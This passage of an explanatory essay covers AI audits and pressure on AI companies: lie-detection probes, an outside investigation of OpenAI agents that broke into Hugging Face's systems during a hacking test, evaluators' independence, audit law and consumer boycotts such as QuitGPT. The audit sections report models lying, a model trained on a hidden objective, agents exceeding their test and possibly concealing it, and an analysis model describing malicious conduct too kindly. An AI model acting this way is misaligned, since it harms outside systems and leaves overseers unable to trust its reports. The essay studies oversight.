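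These probes were much worse at detecting other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Probes for two of the models did no better than guessing when a question touched on something harmful and the model gave a different answer from its usual one. Extra training data often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had learned the signs of a model following an instruction to lie.

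The paper suggests that companies and auditors could bargain, with more data making up for less access. The results support this for measuring unequal treatment, but much less for detecting lies, and detecting lies matters more if the concern is that a model might deceive its developers. If a company offered thousands of extra questions instead of access to one hidden layer, the offer would usually be worth less than it seemed.

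The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each. In the third, the researchers knew which answers were lies and could train the probe on them, which a real auditor usually can't. The researchers did not test access to weights, training data or internal documents. In an earlier exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

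### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) details the terms of the investigation. On 29 July, about two weeks after the incident, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered what the agents had done and why, including which models were involved and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

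Under the agreement, the investigators were not to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. A regulator would probably ask these questions.

The investigators had expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They spent six days there and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

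At first, OpenAI gave the auditors about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. An auditor in this position can't tell what the company has left out. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them another 1,196 records, some of them duplicates, which it had selected with a simple text search. To check for gaps, the auditors took 100 random messages that the agents had sent and looked for each in the records. They concluded that the agents in their records had sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Financial auditors routinely look for missing entries this way, but here the check depended on OpenAI, which could have refused to supply the extra records.

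The three investigators did not have time to read most of the records because of their length, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data at one point, invented differences between two sets of records, and described one agent's malicious behaviour too kindly. The model had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They could have avoided this conflict of interest by using another company's model, but only if OpenAI had let a competitor's system read its records.

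METR's policy is not to accept payment from companies for such assessments. It relies mainly on donations, including about $17 million from a 2024 fundraising round organised by the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative. However, OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

By refusing fees, METR removed one reason to please OpenAI, but it still needed access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew that a bad experience for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They admitted that these concerns had influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Most auditors face similar pressure, though few disclose it in their reports.

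OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report. It also removed some figures and some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company.

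The investigators had some leverage because they could have withheld that statement if OpenAI had removed something vital. But readers have to trust the investigators' judgement about what was important.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the assessment's short visits and reliance on AI, and called the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Goyal and colleagues, who have no such dispute with the company, see the narrow questions and OpenAI's power to redact as signs that nobody has settled what powers an AI auditor should have. They add that the incident did not trigger California's rule on reporting serious accidents.

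The investigators concede most of these points. Nothing suggests that OpenAI suppressed a finding that would have changed their answers. But the company helped choose the questions, and the ones it left out could have embarrassed it more.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. He said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day, and the company later promised assessors "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

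In private, the companies asked for more control than these promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal would have employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and another would stop anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets, but it would also prevent the few people with the skills for this work from comparing two companies' practices at first hand.

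Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. This gives Anthropic more control over new evaluators, which have the least experience of disagreeing with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

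Both companies could say this truthfully and still influence a report a great deal, because readers judging a risk sometimes need the facts that a company hides from its rivals. Reuters saw a contract that let an AI company stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without its consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone tells them so.

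Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also helps its clients use Claude, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on the chatbot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so it can hardly depend on Anthropic, but the people who manage the relationship may still have good reasons to protect it. The people who managed Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron had such reasons, even though Andersen did not depend on Enron.

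On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

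A separate METR study, begun before these pledges, shows how much a company can redact without changing the conclusion. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In August, METR's investigators could say that nothing important had been left out without disclosure. This time, METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that statement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow progress.

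McCandlish argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. This is a good reason not to publish them, but it means readers must take an important conclusion on trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise: the public gets a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator get the full one. The regulator could then check the analysis without revealing the sensitive details to competitors.

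The report was awkward for Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and while METR was still gathering evidence, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic still allowed publication, which is some evidence that it did not use redactions to hide bad news. But McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, so it is unclear what Anthropic would do about a finding it disputed.

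### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, two months after Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Mother Jones describes most of the limits:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards | OpenAI says the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
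| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months at OpenAI, which selects the staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
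| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and improve alignment | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish what it finds |

OpenAI says that, depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, none of which are visible to an outsider testing ChatGPT through its public website. METR had said in October that an evaluator should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI falls short of that because it selects the documents and interviewees, and in many cases the individual members of the assessors' teams also need its approval.

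In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily. He also says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access, and worries that the company is retreating from it. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still give assessors more access.

Goodfire's work is valuable, but it is closer to engineering than to auditing. Its researchers will help OpenAI fix faults during training, so they are badly placed to judge whether the fixes worked. OpenAI would need a different assessor for that. Congress restricted accounting firms' consulting after Enron for much the same reason.

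Another weakness of Apollo's interviews is that OpenAI selects the interviewees. It may not choose an employee who thinks managers ignored a warning, even though an assessor would obviously want to talk to her. Financial auditors also speak mostly to people the company suggests, but they can insist on seeing others and refuse to sign the accounts if the company says no. Apollo could refuse to publish a favourable report, but nobody would have to stop using or selling the model.

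### Voluntary promises and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers each company agreed to: technical controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed.

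The one-page accord is voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding" and described the approach as "self-policing", according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord does not appoint an auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards themselves.

Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI audits, points out that the accord does not say who is qualified to assess a model, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). A developer could therefore keep its promise either by inviting a demanding evaluator or by hiring a firm that had helped design its safeguards. Desai would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her reading of the accord is correct.

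In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, the narrower law he signed in 2025, also contained an audit requirement until legislators removed it shortly before the final vote. The table compares the accord with the vetoed bill and the EU's Digital Services Act.

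| | White House accord | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays | Left to the company | The company | The company |
| Who sees the result | A committee of the company's board | The public, with redactions; the state attorney general could demand the full report | The public, with confidential parts removed; regulators get the full report |
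| What follows a bad result | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | The attorney general could sue over breaches of the law | The company must adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain its refusal, and risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its turnover |

All three let the company choose its auditor, so making audits compulsory would not by itself solve the problem that Gujarat's experiment addressed. The laws differ from the accord mainly in what happens after the audit. A regulator who can read the full report can notice a suspicious redaction, and a company that ignores a serious warning may have to explain itself to a court.

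On 10 September 2026 Newsom approved SB 1119, a law on children's safety with companion chatbots. Goyal and colleagues list it among recent laws that require audits or similar assessments. It addresses the kind of harm in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths but does little about hacking by a developer's unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would set federal audit requirements for frontier AI companies. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

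Evidence from voluntary audits can still have legal consequences. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Prosecutors and plaintiffs can use a published investigation to decide which documents to demand. This makes the reports more powerful, but a company's lawyers may respond by advising it to agree to narrower questions next time. Unless a law requires an audit, a company can also avoid the risk by not inviting auditors.

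Large customers and insurers could make it expensive for AI developers to refuse audits, even without a new regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence, and require suppliers to insure against AI risks. Insurers would want honest audits because they would have to pay for accidents. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that government contracts are valuable enough for the threat of losing them to work. But in that dispute the government used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions on a model, and an administration that prefers self-policing may have little interest in demanding stricter audits.

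## Consumer boycotts, from Montgomery to ChatGPT

Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has far less bargaining power than a government department or a large insurer. She can only cancel, and the developer will hardly notice. A boycott gives customers more power because many of them leave at once and for the same reason.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond to a company that disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A company loses money when customers leave, but their departure doesn't show what it did wrong. Complaints do, but managers can ignore them if the customers keep paying. Exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most are often the first to leave. Hirschman warned that competing companies may exchange unhappy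 customers without improving.

He placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice. Boycotters leave, but they say why and promise to return if the company changes its policy.

A boycott can hurt a company by reducing its sales or damaging its reputation. The reputational damage can occur even if the boycotters keep buying, because investors, staff, regulators and other customers read about the dispute and may think worse of the company. Its managers may give in to end the publicity.

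Large numbers of customers will stop buying a product only if they have a substitute. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who promoted the boycott of ChatGPT, argued in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* that the great boycotts of the past succeeded because anyone could easily choose a different coffee or beer. In 2023 American conservatives stopped buying Bud Light after the brand worked with a transgender influencer. Similar beers stood on the same shelf at the same price, and within a few months Bud Light had lost roughly a quarter of its American sales.

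A boycott also needs a clear demand. If managers can't tell what would end the campaign, they have little reason to concede anything, and customers won't know when to come back.

The hardest requirement is getting enough people to join. Suppose a change in the company's policy is worth $1,000 to a customer, and she would pay $10 to avoid the trouble of switching. If her leaving has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the boycott succeeds, her expected gain from joining is a tenth of a cent. If she cares only about her own gain, she should let other people boycott and enjoy the result. Many people join anyway, because they dislike giving money to a company they disapprove of or because their friends would notice if they stayed. A good substitute helps here too, since it makes switching less trouble.

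Even a boycott with many supporters may have less effect than its size suggests. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) models customers and investors who want companies to pollute less. If a tenth of customers refuse to buy from polluters, the polluters' goods get cheaper and indifferent customers buy more of them, so fewer than a tenth of companies clean up. In the model, shareholders who keep their shares and vote for cleaner production reduce pollution more, provided that most shareholders care at least slightly about the harm.

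### What the newspapers cover

Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, has done the most thorough research on which boycotts work. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011), his assistants searched five national newspapers for boycotts of companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005 and found 133 boycotts with 189 targets. According to the paper, at least a quarter of the prominent boycotts in earlier studies, including King's own, won some concession.

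In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage. Coverage had a larger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. King doubts that lost sales explain why companies concede. People who support a boycott in public rarely change what they buy, according to CorpComms Magazine's *It’s time to talk to the activists* (2021).

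The success rate may overstate how often boycotts work. King's data include only boycotts that a national newspaper mentioned, and most of the others probably achieved nothing. Journalists may also write more about campaigns that already look likely to win. A concession can also be small. In 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called for a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to spend 35 per cent more on minority businesses. This was a real success for Jackson, but it hardly threatened the way Toyota made money.

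King also measured how investors reacted. He estimated from the previous 239 days of trading how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then compared the actual return on the day of the announcement and the day after with the return this predicted. On average the shares did 0.43 per cent worse than predicted, but the results varied so much between companies (the standard deviation was 3.62) that the difference could be due to chance.

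Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that King found the target's share price fell by nearly 1 per cent for each day of national print coverage. But after the first reports, the average target appeared in only 0.6 further articles over the next six months, and none appeared in more than six. Boycotts drew more coverage when they had demonstrations, celebrity supporters or a large, formal organisation behind them, though none of these affected the share price directly. Admired companies lost less share value at first but attracted more coverage afterwards.

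Politicians also see the press coverage of boycotts. After being boycotted, companies have tended to give less money to election campaigns, and politicians have returned a larger share of what they received.

King's data end in 2005, and he suspects that boycotts have since become somewhat less effective. He told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that he had never seen so many announced in so short a time, and that a company might now do better to "wait it out" until the public moves on.

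### South Africa and Tesla

In the 1980s, universities, churches and pension funds sold their shares in companies that did business in South Africa, hoping to weaken the apartheid government. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined what happened to share prices when legislators or shareholders increased the pressure, and when companies announced they were leaving South Africa. It found little discernible effect on the banks and companies involved, which did so little business there that investors barely cared whether they stayed.

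Ivo Welch, one of the three, later said the same of South Africa's own economy. He told an audience at the University of California, Los Angeles, that the Johannesburg stock exchange showed no significant change even after Congress imposed trade and lending restrictions in 1986. A student activist who attended replied that selling shares was a political tool rather than an economic one, the Daily Bruin (2014) reported. The reply is reasonable, because a study of share prices can't show whether the campaign made apartheid shameful or persuaded Congress to pass the restrictions. Share prices may also show no change if investors already expected the effect.

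Banks did far more immediate damage to South Africa than shareholders did. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand fell sharply, and the government closed the stock exchange for several days and suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. The banks had faced protests at home, but they also feared losing their money because of the unrest in South Africa. The country could not easily replace them as lenders. When a university sells its shares in a company, by contrast, the company loses nothing if someone else buys them.

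Tesla offers better evidence that customers can punish a company severely. Elon Musk, its chief executive, bought Twitter in October 2022 and became a prominent supporter of the Republicans, although Tesla's best customers were Democrats. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) used monthly vehicle registrations in each American county to estimate the sales Tesla lost as a result.

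Before October 2022, Tesla's sales were growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. For every 10,000 vehicles on the road, the gap in monthly sales between an entirely Democratic county and an entirely Republican one would have widened by about 0.15 Teslas each month. Afterwards it narrowed by about 0.05 a month, a change of 0.20. Monthly growth in sales of other electric and hybrid cars in Democratic counties rose by almost exactly the same amount, which suggests that nearly every lost Tesla buyer bought one of those instead.

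If the earlier trend had continued, Tesla would have sold 1.02 million more cars by April 2025, or 67 per cent more than it did. A second method, which compared Teslas with rival cars in the same counties, gave 1.26 million, or 83 per cent more. The researchers estimate that monthly sales by early 2025 would have been about two and a half times as high without Musk's politics.

These effects are very large, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Tesla's models were ageing while its rivals were launching new ones. If the rivals' new models appealed especially to Democrats, both methods would wrongly attribute some of the lost sales to Musk. The researchers also assume that his politics did not attract extra Republican buyers, which surveys support. The loss would still be enormous if it were half the estimate.

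But it's unclear whether the loss constrained Musk. In April 2025, after Tesla reported a 71 per cent fall in quarterly profit, he told investors he would spend less time working for the Trump administration, and he left at the end of May. The rules limited his temporary government job to 130 days a year anyway. Tesla's shareholders then approved a pay package that could be worth up to $1 trillion, and by late 2026 he was helping to lead a Pentagon panel on future weapons. People protested at Tesla showrooms, but most buyers who went elsewhere shared no demand that Musk could have met to win them back.

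### The bus boycott and the lawsuit

Bregman compared the ChatGPT campaign with the Montgomery bus boycott. In a post quoted on an online forum under the title *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, he said that the people of Montgomery had taken on one bus company in one city and broken segregated transport within a year. His account leaves out the lawsuit against bus segregation, and the boycott was difficult.

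On 1 December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks, a black seamstress, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white man. Black people made up about three-quarters of the city's bus passengers. The Women's Political Council, a local group that had complained about the buses for years, printed thousands of leaflets overnight asking black passengers to stay off the buses on 5 December. Almost all of them did, and that evening a mass meeting voted to continue the boycott. A new organisation took charge, with the 26-year-old minister Martin Luther King Jr. as its president.

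At first the Montgomery boycotters asked for politer drivers, black drivers on mainly black routes, and seating in order of arrival, with black people filling the bus from the back and white people from the front. They did not ask for integration, but the company's lawyer said that even this seating rule would break the segregation laws.

The boycotters had no rival bus company to switch to, so they organised about 300 cars to carry people between dozens of pick-up points. Many others walked for miles. When insurers cancelled the cars' policies, the organisers got cover through Lloyd's of London. They had less trouble with people leaving the effort to others, because neighbours could see anyone who took the bus.

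The bus company lost most of its passengers, cut routes and raised its fares by half. In April 1956, after newspapers wrongly reported that the US Supreme Court had outlawed segregation on all local buses, the company told its drivers to stop enforcing segregation. City officials threatened to arrest the drivers, then got a state judge to order the company to keep segregating its passengers. The boycott had given the company a strong reason to want segregation to end, but it had not persuaded the city.

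The city's leaders didn't depend on bus fares, and few black citizens could vote against them. They had car pool drivers stopped and fined. Someone bombed King's house, and a grand jury charged about 90 of the boycott's leaders under an old law against boycotts.

On 1 February 1956, two days after the bombing, the lawyer Fred Gray sued the city in federal court on behalf of several black women whom drivers or police had mistreated. One of them, Claudette Colvin, had been 15 when police arrested her, nine months before Parks. In June, a three-judge court relied on *Brown v. Board of Education* to rule 2 to 1 in *Browder v. Gayle* that segregation on Montgomery's buses was unconstitutional, and the city appealed.

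The Supreme Court upheld the ruling on 13 November. That same day, with King in the courtroom, a state judge granted the city an injunction against the car pool. The boycotters had to walk or share rides informally until the federal order reached Montgomery on 20 December. They returned to the buses the next morning, after 381 days, and sat where they liked.

The lawsuit ended segregation on the buses, and Gray could probably have won it without a boycott, since the judges' reasoning did not depend on one. The boycott alone would probably have failed, as the legal historian Robert Glennon concluded in 1991. The injunction against the car pool supports his conclusion.

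The boycott did, however, help put the ruling into practice. Almost nothing changed in Southern schools for ten years after *Brown*, and several Southern cities kept their buses segregated long after the Montgomery ruling. In Montgomery, thousands of people had learned from a year of acting together that the others would turn up. They were ready to use the front seats on the first day, and they kept using them after gunmen began firing at the buses.

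### Quitting ChatGPT

The campaign against ChatGPT, called QuitGPT, began over political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that raises money to support Donald Trump. Early in the campaign, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that thousands of people had pledged to leave ChatGPT.

Far more joined after 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude was an obvious substitute because it was free to try and worked in much the same way. The campaign also recommended Google's Gemini, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. This was an odd choice for people angry about military contracts, because Google also had a Pentagon AI contract, with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's.

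Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps, published the most widely repeated figures. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives these changes for the United States, each compared with the day before:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Removals, Saturday 28 February | Up 295% | No figure |
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | Up 14% | Up 37% |
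| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | Down 13% | Up 51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | Down 13% | Up 5% |
| One-star reviews, Saturday 28 February | Up 775% | No figure |

A 295 per cent rise means about four times as many people removed the app as on the previous day. Lee doesn't say how many people removed it. Removing the app does not cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT on the web.

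The fall in daily users was less dramatic than it looks, because many people use ChatGPT for work or school and some of them would have stayed away on a Saturday anyway. American daily users were down only 2 per cent from the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 per cent on Monday 2 March.

Claude gained far more, relative to its size. It reached the top of Apple's American app chart on 28 February, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March it passed ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time, by Sensor Tower's count. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that another firm, Similarweb, put Claude's downloads that week at roughly 20 times their January level but warned that other factors may have contributed. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

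The campaign soon claimed 2.5 million participants. According to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), that figure includes people who cancelled a subscription, people who pledged to stop using ChatGPT and people who shared news of the boycott on social media. Someone who shared a post and kept using ChatGPT therefore counts as much as someone who cancelled. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

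Paying customers matter more to OpenAI than that percentage suggests. ChatGPT had roughly 50 million of them, according to *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026). If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost 5 per cent of its paying customers and $600 million a year, about 3 per cent of its revenue at the end of 2025.

The organisers' own estimate of cancellations is much lower. In a later interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, they said 4.5 million people had joined but that they had directly caused just over 200,000 to cancel. At $20 a month each, those cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or about 0.25 per cent of its revenue. The organisers also said removals had risen by almost 600 per cent, twice Sensor Tower's figure for the first day. The non-profit that interviewed them had not verified any of the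 organisers' figures.

OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year in late 2025, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. The boycott did not cripple the company, but revenue might have grown faster without it. Nobody has estimated the boycott's effect on ChatGPT as Gillingham and colleagues did for Tesla, which would require comparing places or groups of people that had different reasons to be angry.

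Beyond the first few weeks, Claude's rise and ChatGPT's losses are also hard to attribute to the boycott. Alberto points out that ChatGPT's share of American mobile users had already fallen from 69 to 45 per cent in the year to January 2026, before most people had heard of the campaign. Gemini and Grok, Musk's chatbot, took much of what it lost. Given the timing, the boycott, or the dispute behind it, is the most likely cause of the jump in removals on 28 February and of much of the jump in Claude's downloads. By summer, customers had many other reasons to choose one chatbot over another.

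### A revised Pentagon contract

OpenAI changed its agreement with the Pentagon within three days, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both versions. The original let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with" existing laws and orders. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that this wording did not guarantee the limits OpenAI claimed to have secured.

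The original wording did not clearly cover the location records, browsing histories and financial details that agencies can buy from commercial brokers. Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to reopen the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published new language under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second clause applied this restriction to data the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a further agreement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not yet signed it.

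The clause on purchased data was an improvement, but the new wording forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon could say that it had collected Americans' data by accident while watching foreigners. The new clauses did not mention weapons, so the contract still required human control of them only where law or Pentagon policy did. OpenAI argued that its models could not run fully autonomous weapons anyway, because the Pentagon could access the models only through OpenAI's cloud.

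OpenAI could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke it, but the public has no such right. If both parties later wanted to drop the clauses, no user could stop them, and the boycotters would have to notice the change and start again.

The timing suggests that the boycott may have contributed to the revision, but journalists, lawyers and OpenAI's own employees were also attacking the contract that weekend. Altman admitted, first in a message to staff, that OpenAI should not have rushed the deal out on a Friday and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said he wanted to make the point about surveillance clear because there had been "so much focus" on it. The lost subscriptions can't have mattered much after only three days. If the boycott helped, it did so mostly by making the story bigger, as Brayden King's research would predict.

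The Pentagon also gave up little. An official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. The campaign had also demanded that OpenAI bar its models from autonomous weapons and that its executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political groups. The new clauses met neither demand, and both would have required larger concessions from the company and the government.

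### Revenue that consumers don't control

The revenue a company loses in a boycott depends on how much of it comes from the people who are angry. If consumers bring in 60 per cent of a company's revenue and one in twenty of them leaves, the company loses 3 per cent. If they bring in 10 per cent, the same boycott costs it 0.5 per cent. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and OpenAI pays for the computers that answer them. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses a possible subscriber and someone to show advertisements to, but its costs also fall.

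Businesses are harder to recruit. A company that has built an AI model into its own software would have to test and adapt a replacement, and its purchasing managers answer for price and reliability. But businesses have far more force than shoppers when they threaten to leave, which is how the clothing brands made Bangladeshi factories carry out safety repairs. One QuitGPT supporter at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures urging the university to cancel an OpenAI contract that the organisers said was worth more than $1 million a year. By that figure, OpenAI would lose as much revenue as if more than 4,000 people cancelled their subscriptions. In Hirschman's terms, the staff and students asking for this are using voice to get a large customer to use exit.

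AI companies also depend on investors, because they spend heavily in the hope of later profits. An investor who expects most of those profits to come from automating office work won't worry much about losing 200,000 subscribers. Going public may make OpenAI more sensitive to bad publicity, since its share price would react to daily news. QuitGPT seems to have seen an opportunity in this. It issued a new statement after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

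Consumers can hardly boycott a state, because they can't take their taxes to a competitor and most can't easily move abroad. They can only boycott the companies a government relies on and hope that those companies pass the pressure on. In Montgomery, the bus company gave in to the boycott, but the city forced it to keep segregating its buses. When the Pentagon lost one supplier in a dispute over contract terms, it found another within hours.

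A government can also punish a company much more heavily than consumers can. Accepting the Pentagon's terms cost OpenAI about $48 million a year in subscriptions, by the organisers' figures. Anthropic estimated that refusing them could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic also won many new customers, but another company facing the same choice would probably worry more about the Pentagon than about its users.

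### Pressure from employees

Employees can often put more pressure on a company than customers can, because they are harder to replace. A few thousand people in the world know how to train the most advanced AI models, and several companies want to hire them. They also know what their employer is doing before the public does. QuitGPT's organisers said that technology workers had "immense power to change policy from within" and that they hoped to encourage them.

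In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The protest involved far fewer people than QuitGPT's 2.5 million, and Google gave up a contract instead of revising its wording. But the promise was self-imposed, and Google dropped it in February 2025. The company had also become less tolerant of protest, dismissing about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

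OpenAI's staff showed even greater power in November 2023, after the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Their threat worked better than any consumer boycott of an AI company has, but they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee their chief executive. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt.

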